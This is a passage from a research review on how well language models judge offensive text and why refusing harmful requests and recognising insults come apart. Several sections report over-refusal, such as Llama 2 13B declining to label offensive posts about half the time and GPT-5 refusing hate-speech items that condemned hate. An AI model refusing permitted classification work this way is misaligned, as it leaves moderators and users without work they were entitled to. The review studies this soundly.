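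| Model | DETESTS | HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemo | 0.31 / 0.95 | 0.34 / 0.96 | 0.30 / 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 / 0.93 | 0.03 / 0.85 | 0.02 / 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B | 0.04 / 0.89 | 0.01 / 0.42 | −0.02 / −0.75 |

Nemo's labels produced almost exactly the same ranking of the classifiers as the human labels did. Llama's labels were barely better than chance, but they still got most of the order right. The rankings became unreliable only when a model's agreement with the raters was close to zero or negative. The F1 scores were less reliable than the rankings. Scores based on Llama's labels differed from the human-based scores by about 0.34 to 0.36 on average, so the labels could help show which classifier was better but not how good it was.

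This is a real use for a cheap judge, but the test was easy because it used random flips. Such errors are spread evenly, so they mostly shrink the differences between classifiers without reversing them. Real classifiers make systematic errors. If a classifier wrongly flags text for containing "you" and the judge does too, the judge will count those false alarms as correct and may rank that classifier above a better one. Becker and colleagues saw a possible case of this when OpenAI's moderation service ranked first against labels from GPT-5-mini, which is also made by OpenAI.

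Piot and colleagues recommend checking the ranking against human labels on the dataset in question before relying on it. That check should use real classifiers and include comments with "you", quoted abuse and the names of different groups. Relying on the judge is less risky when it compares versions of one classifier that differ mainly in how many mistakes they make, or when, as in Threadsafe, it helps choose which comments people should label.

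## Models that refuse harmful requests but misjudge offensive text

In a 2024 test, Meta's chat model Llama 2 7B gave a harmful answer to only 4 of 1,442 harmful requests. In another test that year, the same model recognised 19% of 2,407 offensive posts. These results suggest that a model can refuse almost every harmful request and still often miss offensive text. But both figures depend heavily on how the researchers asked the question, and some models failed because they refused to answer, not because they misjudged the post.

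### Sixteen models on the same posts

The 19% comes from Dönmez and colleagues, who tested 16 models, from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT-IML to GPT-4, on Social Bias Frames. The main test used 4,347 posts. A smaller test used 182 posts from the corpus's microaggression material, 95 of them offensive. The team left out posts that raters had labelled "maybe", which makes both tests easier than real moderation.

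Each model received three versions of a prompt to judge whether the post was offensive. The first required only a yes or no, the second a yes or no with a brief explanation, and the third a reply starting with "Yes, because" or "No, because". A program searched the replies for set phrases and counted every reply that fitted neither label as an error.

The table shows results for six of the models on the main test, averaged over the three prompts. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

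| Model | Offensive posts recognised | Harmless posts recognised | No usable answer | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89% | 83% | 0% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 59% | 86% | 3% | 73% |
| Llama 2 70B | 53% | 68% | 14% | 69% |
| Llama 2 13B | 16% | 17% | 79% | 77% |
| Llama 2 7B | 19% | 88% | 3% | 51% |
| Falcon 40B | 88% | 13% | 10% | 61% |

GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.88 for offensive posts, and GPT-3.5 reached 0.84. Most of the open models scored close to or below a program that calls every post offensive, which would be right 55% of the time. Size did not reliably predict performance, since Mistral 7B beat several much larger models.

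The two smaller Llama models had low F1 scores for different reasons. Llama 2 7B nearly always answered, but it called almost everything harmless and was right only about half the time. Llama 2 13B scored low mostly because it gave no usable answer to about four posts in five. When it did answer, it was right 77% of the time, slightly more often than Mistral, though it may have answered mainly the easier posts.

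Falcon 40B had the opposite bias to Llama 2 7B. It recognised 88% of the offensive posts, but only because it labelled nearly every post offensive. Vicuna 33B, another open chat model, did much the same.

#### What the 19% conceals

Llama 2 7B's 19% is an average of very different results from three prompts. The model recognised 1.7% of the offensive posts when the prompt asked for a bare yes or no, 0.1% when it also asked for an explanation, and 54.8% when it specified the opening words of the answer. With the last prompt, the model still recognised 70% of the harmless posts, so it could tell the two apart, but only slightly.

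For Llama 2 70B, by contrast, asking for an explanation raised the share of offensive posts it recognised from 8% to 78%. The model gave its explanation after answering yes or no, so the request itself seems to have changed how often it answered yes, as with Falcon in the test by Atreja and colleagues. GPT-4's results varied by only about one percentage point.

Also, the raters had judged whether a post could be offensive to anyone, while the models had to judge whether it was offensive. A model could reasonably answer no to a mild joke that would offend a few people. This difference may explain some of the misses by the better models, but it hardly explains a result of 0.1%. The GPT models may also have had an unfair advantage, because Dönmez and colleagues could not rule out that OpenAI had trained them on these posts.

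Both GPT models reached an F1 of 0.83 on the microaggression set. GPT-4 recognised 81% of the offensive posts in that set, compared with 89% in the main test. The microaggression set has only 95 offensive posts, so this difference is suggestive at best.

### Replies that did not answer the question

Llama 2 13B refused to answer about 48% of the time on average, and between 34% and 63% depending on the prompt. In some refusals, it treated a question about an offensive post as an offensive request. For example, it answered, "I cannot answer this question as it contains profanity and is offensive." This is close to the correct answer, that the post is offensive, but it counts as a failure.

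Dönmez and colleagues also found several other kinds of failed reply:

- **Both answers.** The Dolly models, an early open family, often said that a post was offensive and then that it wasn't.
- **Repetition.** About 10% of Llama 2 13B's replies just repeated the post or the prompt.
- **Calling the post hypothetical.** Llama 2 13B also replied that a post was not real, as if that settled the matter.
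- **Everything else.** One model continued the conversation by announcing that it played basketball.

The refusal rate may be somewhat overstated. Several printed replies stop mid-sentence, which suggests a limit on their length. One reply classed as a refusal says that the model is just an AI and aims to give a neutral assessment, and a longer reply might have included that assessment.

The GPT models almost never failed to answer. GPT-4 didn't judge one post, which set up a joke about a Black man walking into a bar but had no punchline. It replied that it couldn't judge an incomplete post, which the researchers considered reasonable.

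A website can handle a refusal more easily than a wrong answer, because software can detect that a reply contains no verdict and send the comment to a moderator. When a model wrongly answers "no" about an insult, the reply looks the same as a correct "no". However, a model that refuses half the time would save the moderator little work.

### Swear words and stereotypes

To find out what affected the models' judgments, Dönmez and colleagues sorted all 4,529 posts with two word lists. The first list identified 1,522 posts that contained profanity. The second, a list of words associated with stereotypes, identified another 1,043 of the remaining posts, which left 1,964 with words from neither list. The team then compared how often the models and the human raters called the posts in each group offensive.

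The raters labeled posts with profanity offensive more often than posts without it, so profanity is a useful clue. But many models relied on it too much. The smallest OPT-IML model labeled posts offensive almost exclusively when they contained profanity. Even the GPT models flagged profane posts noticeably more often than the raters did.

Llama 2 13B's failures fit this pattern too. When a post contained profanity, it either called the post offensive or gave no usable answer, and it failed to answer these posts even more often than others. On the microaggressions, it recognised 32% of the offensive posts, twice the share it recognised in the main test, probably because subtle slights contain fewer of the words that made it refuse.

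Mistral 7B, the larger OPT-IML model and both GPT models judged fewer of the posts with stereotype words to be offensive than the raters did. One post in the corpus is a pun about the hanging of gay men in Saudi Arabia. It contains no swear word, and a reader has to understand the joke to see why it is offensive.

This is decent evidence that the models relied on swear words, but weaker evidence that they failed to recognize stereotypes. The stereotype group excludes every post with a listed swear word, so a model that relies on swearing would do badly there even if it could recognize stereotypes. A word associated with a stereotype can also appear in a harmless sentence. The comparison uses overall percentages, so a model could match the raters' percentage while flagging the wrong posts. A cleaner test would add or remove a swear word without changing the rest of the post, as Yue and Vance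 did with "you".

### The same harmful requests, used in three ways

Dönmez and colleagues did not test whether their models refused harmful requests, so their study covers only one side of the gap. Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024), in *SG-Bench*, tested both sides with 13 models and the same 1,442 requests. The requests cover six kinds of harm, including toxic content, stereotyping and misinformation. One asks for a script that exploits weaknesses in software. Each request appears in three tasks:

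1. **Direct request.** The model receives the request, and Llama Guard judges whether the reply is harmful.
2. **Multiple choice.** The model sees the request with two answers, one that refuses and one that complies, and has to pick the better one.
3. **Safety judgement.** The model sees the request with one of these answers and has to say whether the answer is safe or unsafe.

GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals. To get the harmful answers, the researchers wrote a compliant first sentence and had an older OpenAI model continue from there. The table shows the percentage of items that each model failed.

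| Model | Direct request | Multiple choice | Safety judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.0 | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.0 | 20.5 | 10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.7 | 15.4 | 40.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.4 | 31.6 | 32.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3 | 56.2 | 26.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.1 | 66.1 | 43.0 |

All 13 models did worse on both judgement tasks than on direct requests. GPT-3.5 gave no harmful answers to direct requests, but preferred the harmful answer or failed to choose in a fifth of the multiple-choice items. Llama 3 8B did worse than its predecessors on both judgement tasks.

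#### Refusals and misjudgements

Mou and colleagues split five models' multiple-choice failures into refusals to choose and wrong choices. The figures are again percentages of all items.

| Model | Refused to choose | Chose the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.2 | 20.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8 | 14.6 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 0.5 | 46.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 13.9 | 17.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.6 | 52.6 |

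Refusals therefore explain little of the gap, except for Llama 2 13B, where they make up 44% of the failures. Excluding refusals, it chose correctly 79% of the time, while Llama 2 7B managed only 45%, slightly worse than guessing. On the offensive posts, the two models were right 77% and 51% of the time when they answered. The tasks are too different for the similarity in these figures to mean much, but in both studies the larger model often refused when it could probably have answered correctly, while the smaller one answered and did no better than chance.

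#### Why the failure rates are hard to compare

A program that refuses everything would score perfectly on the direct requests without recognising harm, since all of them are harmful. On the safety judgements, a program that labels every answer "unsafe" would fail half the items, because half the answers are refusals. So the rise from 0.3% to 26.7% for Llama 2 7B doesn't mean the model was about 90 times worse at one task than the other. A fairer comparison would include harmless requests and count refusing them as a failure.

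Another weakness of the multiple-choice task is that models must choose the better answer, not the safer one. A model that can identify an answer as harmful may still choose it over a refusal because it does what the user asked. The safety judgement task avoids this problem because models judge safety directly. Six of the 13 models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, failed less often on it than on multiple choice. The other seven failed more often, so a preference for helpful answers can't fully explain the failures.

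More importantly for moderation, the items concern answers to harmful requests, not insults that people post online. Recognising that a reply helps somebody break into a computer requires different knowledge from recognising that "Surprisingly well argued, for a woman" is demeaning. Mou and colleagues show that a model can refuse harmful requests and still misjudge whether answers to them are harmful, but their failure rates do not measure how many offensive comments a model would miss on a website.

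#### Examples helped more than reasoning

Mou and colleagues also added three worked examples to the prompts. This lowered the failure rate on safety judgements for ten of the 13 models, often by a lot. Llama 3 8B's rate fell from 43.0% to 15.6%, and that of ChatGLM3 6B, a small Chinese model, fell from 50.1% to 14.9%. The examples probably showed the models how to answer and where to draw the line between safe and unsafe, since three are far too few to teach a model what harm is. If so, the original scores understated what these models could recognise.

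On the multiple-choice items, the examples helped eight models but hurt five. GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate rose from 6.5% to 24.7%, and Claude 3 Haiku's from 4.3% to 12.5%. The paper's statement that examples helped almost all models is therefore true only of the safety judgements.

Telling the models to reason before answering worsened their results in 23 of the 26 comparisons. On safety judgements, GPT-3.5's failure rate rose from 10.6% to 21.8%, while GPT-4 Turbo's barely changed. Mou and colleagues suggest that a model may write harmful material while reasoning and then be influenced by it. Refusals or unreadable replies could also be responsible. Llama 3 8B failed 68% of the safety judgements after reasoning, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so simply being unable to tell safe from unsafe answers can't explain its result. The published results do not separate refusals from wrong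 judgements for this test.

### Evidence that the two abilities go together

An earlier benchmark seems to show the opposite. In *SafetyBench*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2023) tested 25 models on 11,435 multiple-choice questions covering seven areas of safety. They found that models better at recognising safe behaviour were also better at producing it.

To test this, the researchers took 70 difficult Chinese questions, ten from each area, and turned them into ordinary requests. One question is about which of several ways to stop food drying out in a microwave are safe. In the constrained version, a user lists the same methods and asks which are good. In the open version, the user just asks what to do. The researchers then judged by hand whether six models' replies were safe.

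| Model | Multiple choice, correct | Constrained request, safe | Open request, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.6% | 75.7% | 91.4% |
| Baichuan2 13B | 60.0% | 64.3% | 88.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 54.3% | 60.0% | 81.4% |
| InternLM 7B | 50.0% | 54.3% | 78.6% |
| Llama 2 Chinese 13B | 44.3% | 48.6% | 78.6% |
| Baichuan 13B | 22.9% | 38.6% | 75.7% |

The correlation between multiple-choice accuracy and safe replies was 0.99 for the constrained requests and 0.91 for the open ones. The 0.99 is unsurprising because the constrained request is almost the same question as the multiple-choice one. The 0.91 is more interesting, but it is based on six models, and a generally more capable model would probably do better at both tasks.

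The correlation doesn't contradict the gap, because recognising and producing safe text can improve together across models while each model remains much better at producing it. Every model in the table gave safe replies to open requests more often than it answered the multiple-choice questions correctly, and for Baichuan 13B the difference was 53 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model answering freely can avoid the unsafe options that it has to assess in a multiple-choice question.

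#### Scores on offensiveness

Few of those 70 questions concern offensive language, but *SafetyBench* has a separate score for it. Some of its questions ask whether a Chinese social media post is offensive, others ask which of two Wikipedia comments is more toxic, and others ask whether the last reply in a conversation is offensive. The researchers translated the questions so that each is available in Chinese and English. Guessing would score 49.5% in English.

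| Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.9% | 88.0% |
| Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) | 79.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.7% | 80.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 65.1% | 52.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.9% | 67.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.4% | 59.9% |

Without examples, the two Llama 2 chat models did no better than guessing on offensiveness, but they did much better in other areas. On questions about illegal activities, for instance, they scored 62% and 69%, where guessing would give 26%. Flan-T5, which has instruction tuning but isn't a chatbot, slightly beat GPT-3.5 on offensiveness. These scores are clearer evidence for the gap than the correlation is against it.

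Refusals probably don't explain the Llama scores. When a reply contained no single answer, Zhang and colleagues picked an option at random, which would move the score of a model that often refused towards 50%. But they report that this usually affected less than 1% of the questions. Giving Llama 2 7B five examples raised its score by almost 19 points, so it could recognise offensive text better than its first score suggested. But Vicuna 7B's score fell by more than 12 points, so examples don't reliably improve scores here either.

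### Newer models

Some current models have almost stopped refusing to judge whether a text is offensive. When Yue and Vance asked for a one-letter verdict on news comments, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an unusable answer 0.012% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5.5 0.079%. Both missed fewer toxic comments than a single human rater did. Their main weakness was flagging comments that weren't toxic.

Refusals persist in some settings. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) reports that GPT-5 refused 261 items, or 22%, in a test of hate speech detection with images and text. It often refused because an item contained a hateful symbol or word, even when the item condemned hate. A method that presented the task as judging content, not generating it, reduced the refusals to 77, or about one item in fifteen. The items that trigger refusals are likely to be among those a moderator most needs to see.

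Small open models also still tend to overuse one label. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three seven-billion-parameter models on tweets that people had labelled for offensive language or hate speech. The table shows how often each model missed tweets labelled harmful and how often it flagged harmless ones.

| Model | Offensive, missed | Offensive, false alarms | Hate speech, missed | Hate speech, false alarms |
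|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 26.3% | 18.1% | 6.5% | 53.3% |

Zephyr missed almost three-quarters of the offensive tweets, while the other two models flagged more than half of the tweets that were not hate speech. Yet each model was too lenient in some cases and too strict in others. Mistral, for example, also missed almost a third of the offensive tweets, so a single adjustment would not correct both of its errors.

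Zephyr labelled 43% of the tweets as hate speech, the same share as in the human labels. But it happened to miss about as many hateful tweets as it wrongly flagged, so anyone who checked only the total would have thought it accurate.

Kotte also tried three changes to the prompt: stressing safety, describing the model as a labelling function, and asking for brief reasoning. None helped consistently. Asking for reasoning cut the share of hate speech that Zephyr missed from 31.6% to 20.2%, but slightly raised it for the other two models. All three models are small and well behind the best ones available in 2026, so the results are mainly a reason not to choose an old open model because it is cheap.

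Models have also become better at recognizing offensive text, as the high HateCheck scores in Wang and Song's test showed. They are still weak at recognizing it in harder material, and in the *BELLS-O* test even GPT-5.2 caught hate speech far less often than texts about weapons of mass destruction.

The gap has therefore narrowed for the strongest models, mostly because they now answer the question and recognise clear cases. The size of the change is harder to estimate, because none of these newer studies tests the same current models on both direct harmful requests and a large set of offensive posts, and the datasets differ too much to compare the studies' miss rates with those from 2024.

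#### When recognition is ahead of refusal

Some newer studies find the opposite gap. *SDGO* (2025) and *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) both report that models such as Qwen2.5 72B recognised harmful requests far more reliably than they refused them. Similarly, *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) found that several models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, often complied when users supplied harmful text for an otherwise harmless task. When the prompt told them to check the text for safety first, they produced harmful replies less than 5% of the time.

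These results concern dangerous requests and material, so they don't show that the models would recognise a subtle insult. They do show that safety training doesn't always make models better at refusing than at recognising harm. *SG-Bench*'s direct requests were openly harmful and easy to refuse, so models refused nearly all of them. When the later studies made refusing harder, models were better at recognising harm than at refusing.

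## Why refusing and recognising come apart

A chat model may decline to write an insult but call somebody else's insult harmless. It may have had little practice at labelling texts, or its internal signal for harm may be separate from the one that leads to a refusal. It may also fail to work out what an indirect insult implies, or notice the insult but have a higher threshold than the raters for calling it offensive. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions.

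### Training to refuse is not training to label

Llama 2's chat models are a good example of safety training. According to *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), Meta tuned them on adversarial prompts paired with safe replies. It also trained a separate reward model to score replies for safety, then adjusted the chat models towards replies that scored well. Finally, it had the models write replies under an extra instruction to be safe and trained them to give the same replies without that instruction.

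All of this teaches a model how to reply to users. The reward model is trained to judge text, but users talk to the chat model, which learns only from the reward model's scores. The invented examples below show the difference between replying to a user and judging a text. The question on the right follows the format in *Guardians of Discourse* (2024), a study of offensive-language detection in several languages.

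| | Safety training | Training to label |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "Write a joke about how badly women argue." | "Determine whether the following input is offensive or not: Surprisingly well argued, for a woman." |
| Desired output | A polite refusal | "Offensive" |
| What becomes more likely | Declining similar requests | Giving this label to similar texts |

The left-hand example is a request for an insult and contains none for the model to judge. It could still indirectly help the model recognise offensive text, because a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones must be able to tell them apart.

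If lack of practice causes the gap, practice at labelling should narrow it without more safety training, and it does. *Guardians of Discourse* reports that fine-tuning on labelled posts in several languages improved detection, most of all for Flan-T5. Five worked examples also helped Llama 2 7B in the *SafetyBench* test. But labelled texts would probably help under the other explanations too, since they can teach a model what stereotypes imply or which texts the raters consider offensive. The improvement therefore doesn't show that lack of practice caused the gap.

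If models lack practice, some should also fail to give a label at all. *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs for Low-Resource Offensive Language* (2026) tested models on Danish texts with eleven kinds of prompt, and counted any reply in the wrong format as "not offensive". Non-answers made up 21.5% of the outputs counted as "not offensive". They were therefore scored as misses on offensive texts and as correct judgements on harmless ones. This can explain part of the gap for models that struggle with the format, but not for the Claude models that answered nearly every question about news comments.

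### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A model could also represent internally that something is harmful without that information determining what it writes. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for signals of harmfulness and refusal inside chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. They recorded each model's internal state at the last word of the user's request and again at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that the chat format adds to show that the user has finished.

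At each point, they found the centre of two groups of vectors, one from harmful requests that the model refused and one from harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which group the model's mistakes resembled. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model had wrongly answered resembled the harmful group, and harmless requests that it had wrongly refused resembled the harmless group. At the end of the prompt, the wrongly answered requests resembled the harmless group, which the model had also answered, and the wrongly refused requests resembled the harmful group, which it had also refused.

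This suggests that the models registered harm first and settled on a refusal afterwards. However, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in a post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the model may simply have misjudged some requests by the end of the prompt, in which case both points would reflect harm. They therefore changed the internal states directly. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average states for harmful and harmless requests at the last word of the request:

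$$v_{\text{harm}} = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Adding a multiple of the harmfulness direction to the model's internal state for a harmless request made the models refuse it. Adding the corresponding refusal direction, taken from the end of the prompt, also made them refuse. To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a user's request to make a cake could cause harm. The model normally answered "No". It answered "Certainly" when they added the harmfulness direction, but still answered "No" when they added the refusal direction.

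The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction isn't just another refusal signal, because a refusal signal would be unlikely to produce "Certainly". The second result is harder to interpret, because "No" is both the right answer and a natural way to start a refusal. When the request was to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the correct "Certainly" to "No", so this direction seems to make "No" more likely whether or not it is correct.

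This could explain some missed insults. If an offensive post activates the refusal signal, a model that has to answer yes or no may say "No" even though it has recognised the insult. Without a fixed answer format, it might decline instead. In a comment on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, an author says that models could respond in either way. Llama 2 7B's results fit this explanation. It labelled hardly any offensive posts as offensive when asked for a bare yes or no, but more than half when the prompt specified a longer opening. But the paper's experiments used requests to a chatbot, so they don't show that an insult in somebody else's post also activates the refusal signal.

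The separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions seems fairly general, since *HARC* (2026) reports it in five model families. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles. The harmfulness direction also varied more between kinds of harm than the refusal direction did. A model could therefore have a strong signal for dangerous instructions and a weak one for demeaning remarks, which would fit the lower detection rates for hate speech in *BELLS-O*.

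The harm signal can detect harmful requests better than a separate guard model. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that checks whether the model's internal state for a request is closer to its states for harmful or harmless requests. The detector correctly classified 75% of harmful requests phrased to persuade Qwen2 to comply, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) provides some evidence about toxicity specifically. It trained a model with one billion parameters to write less toxic text. Toxicity could still be detected afterwards with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal states as input. Detection stayed accurate when the training relied on a probe. It got much worse when the training relied on a toxicity classifier, but newly trained probes were highly accurate again, so the information was still in the model's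 internal states. The model may not have used that information, though, because a probe learns from labels and can pick up information that plays no part in the model's answers.

### Insults that need unpacking

To judge whether "Surprisingly well argued, for a woman" is offensive, a model has to work out what the remark implies. "Surprisingly" suggests that the writer expected a bad argument, and "for a woman" gives the reason. The remark therefore implies that women usually argue badly, which is demeaning to women. A model can process the meaning of every word correctly and still miss one of these steps.

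If this explains the gap, models should do worse on implied insults than on open ones, and improve when someone spells out the implication. The evidence for the first prediction is mixed. In Dönmez and colleagues' study, GPT-4 did slightly worse on microaggressions than on other offensive posts, but Llama 2 13B did better on them because it refused less often. The explanation is still relevant to newer models, though, since two of those in Wang and Song's study mistook some attacks on women for dislike of one person.

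A model's stated reasons might show where its inference fails. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* examined the reasons of three Llama models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and Ministral 8B on five datasets. The test had three stages:

1. The model said whether a text was toxic and listed its reasons.
2. It saw the list again and had to say whether the judgement needed any more reasons.
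3. If it had called the text toxic, it saw one reason at a time and had to say whether that reason was enough. If it had called the text harmless, it saw the list with one reason missing and had to say whether it needed another.

The models did well at the first stage, but the score mostly measures how confidently they wrote. Confidence in a reason is

$$C = \prod_i p_i^{\,s_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to word $i$ and $s_i$ is a weight that is larger for words that matter more to the meaning. The weights add up to 1, so a reason in which every word had a probability of 0.6 has a confidence of 0.6. The first-stage score is 80% confidence and 20% similarity between the reason and the text. A fluent cliché about harmful stereotypes could score well even if it misinterpreted the remark.

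At the second stage, the largest Llama kept to its list more than 90% of the time. Llama 8B's responses described its list as complete for about 40 to 60% of texts, but added more reasons at least 80% of the time. Ministral's responses described its original reasons as enough only three times in the whole experiment. Ministral and the smallest Llama often just repeated that the text was toxic, so some of these failures were due to not answering the question.

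The third stage produced the lowest scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for treating one reason as enough averaged 0.36 for Llama 8B, 0.10 for the largest Llama and about 0.04 for the other two. The researchers conclude that the models don't understand how individual reasons support a judgement of toxicity. The standard for this stage is questionable, because it assumes that any single reason should be sufficient. For the remark about the woman, "it singles out women" and "it expresses surprise at a good argument" are convincing only together, so a model would lose points for a sensible answer if it classed either one as insufficient.

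The study is therefore decent evidence that small models don't reliably stick to the reasons they give, but it provides little evidence about whether they miss implied insults. The researchers didn't compare the models' reasons with human ones, and they acknowledge that they had no human judgements to check their scores against.

### A different bar

A model may also recognise an insult but answer "no" because it classes the remark as too mild to be offensive. Dönmez and colleagues' raters labelled even mild remarks offensive, so a model with a higher threshold will miss many of those posts even if it recognises the insults.

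Signal detection theory can separate the two problems. It assumes that each text produces an internal signal of some strength, that the signals for offensive and harmless texts each follow a bell curve of the same width, and that the judge flags everything above a bar. If $H$ is the share of offensive texts that it flags and $F$ is the share of harmless ones, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

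where $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the judge tells the texts apart, with 0 for guessing. The criterion, $c$, measures the bar. It is positive for a judge that is reluctant to flag and negative for one that flags readily.

#### Predicting refusals

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) used this method to test whether models can predict their own refusals. Four models were tested on 300 requests, each with two paraphrases, covering ten topics and five levels of harm. For each request, the model predicted whether it would refuse, gave its confidence and rated the harm from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a new conversation. Here, a flag is a model's prediction that it will refuse.

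| Model | Correct predictions | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | +0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | +0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 |

Llama made the most mistakes in predicting its own refusals, even though it was better than GPT-5.2 at distinguishing requests it would refuse from those it would answer. The mistakes came mainly from too low a threshold for predicting refusal. Llama's figures imply that it predicted about 99% of its refusals, but also predicted refusal for about 22% of the requests it went on to answer. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.2 are 85% and 8%.

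The harm ratings also suggest that a model can recognise a request as harmful without refusing it. Errors were most common for requests that Gondil had classed as "likely harmful", usually because a model predicted a refusal and then answered. Gondil suggests that the models recognised these requests as harmful but had a higher threshold for refusing. Higher harm ratings went with more errors, but the correlation was only 0.27.

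On requests about hate speech, the two Claude models correctly predicted their own behaviour 98.9% to 100% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 82.2% of the time. These figures measure only how well the models predict their responses to requests. A model can correctly predict that it will refuse to write a racist joke but fail to recognise one in a comment section. The study also had no human harm ratings to compare with the models' own.

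#### Applying the method to offensive tweets

The same formulas apply to Kotte's results for three small models, where a flag now means that the model classified a tweet as offensive or hateful.

| Model | Offensive, $d'$ | Offensive, $c$ | Hate speech, $d'$ | Hate speech, $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 1.26 | +1.24 | 1.19 | +0.12 |
| Mistral | 1.46 | +0.24 | 1.37 | −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.55 | +0.14 | 1.43 | −0.80 |

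The models were about equally good at telling offensive tweets from inoffensive ones, but they had very different thresholds for calling a tweet offensive. Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive tweets and Qwen missed 26%. If Zephyr's threshold had been low enough to produce as many false alarms as Qwen's, it would have missed about 37%. The difference in thresholds therefore accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between their miss rates.

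This explanation doesn't fit Llama 2 7B's failure nearly as well. Even with the prompt that gave its best result on the offensive posts, its $d'$ was only about 0.6, compared with 2.2 for GPT-4, and changing the threshold for calling a post offensive can't make up for that difference.

However, a low $d'$ doesn't prove that a model misses the insult. The calculation treats the raters' labels as correct, so a model that disagrees with the raters about which posts are worse also gets a low score. Models also don't always have a higher threshold than people. The nine newer models in Sachdeva and Boudol's study called comments hateful more readily than the median rater.

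### Refusals as a toxicity detector

Refusing is related to recognising, since a model's refusals can help detect toxic text. In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 answer 200 messages to chatbots, half of them toxic, 100 times each and counted the refusals. With the best threshold, the refusal rate separated the toxic messages from the harmless ones with 80.5% accuracy, and even a single reply per message gave 78%.

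Using the refusal rate to detect toxic messages works much better than guessing, but it is too crude for a site with few toxic messages. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless messages, it caught half of the toxic ones. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1%, it caught none, apparently because the model refused some harmless messages every time.

Hu and colleagues got better results from the probabilities of possible first words of the reply, which take only one pass through the model to compute. They turned each probability $p$ into log-odds, $\ln p - \ln(1-p)$, and trained a simple classifier on these numbers with 5,082 labelled messages. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught 42.5% of toxic messages, compared with 5.3% for Llama Guard. The test had 4,721 harmless messages, so the threshold for that false alarm rate depends on only about five of them.

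The classifier can use any first word, so its success doesn't come only from refusals. The word "Cannot" alone caught 34% of toxic messages at a false alarm rate of 1%, while Llama Guard caught 50% and the full classifier 81%. Hu and colleagues show that the start of a reply contains a lot of information about harm, but that getting most of it out requires labelled examples.

#### What *Optimus* measured

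Cheruvu and colleagues reported that their "Refusal" method, which uses Llama 2's chat models and no labelled training examples, reached an average F1 of 90.3%, compared with 70% for Perspective. They show the model a conversation, ask whether it is safe to generate the next turn, and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The conversation counts as toxic if "no" has at least half of their total. Despite its name, the method doesn't count refusals. It is essentially the self-diagnosis score with a question closer to what safety training teaches.

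The team tested it on two sets of conversations, each half toxic. The offensive set had 24,000, with insults, threats and hate speech from Reddit and from people trying to provoke chatbots. The specialised set had 4,400, and in the toxic ones a reply agreed with a toxic statement, expressed a biased opinion or ignored signs of distress. The results for the language models are averages over ten wordings of the prompt.

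| System | Offensive, caught | Offensive, false alarms | Offensive, F1 | Specialised, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat 13B | 85.8% | 2.1% | 91.2% | 88.5% |
| Llama 2 chat 7B | 81.9% | 2.5% | 88.8% | 89.4% |
| Llama 2 chat 70B | 72.9% | 7.2% | 79.6% | 76.2% |
| Vicuna 13B | 68.0% | 13.4% | 73.7% | 68.5% |
| OpenAI moderation | 55.3% | 0.5% | 71.0% | 78.1% |
| Perspective | 52.1% | 0.4% | 68.4% | 71.6% |
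| Flan-T5 | 37.8% | 20.5% | 47.5% | 43.1% |

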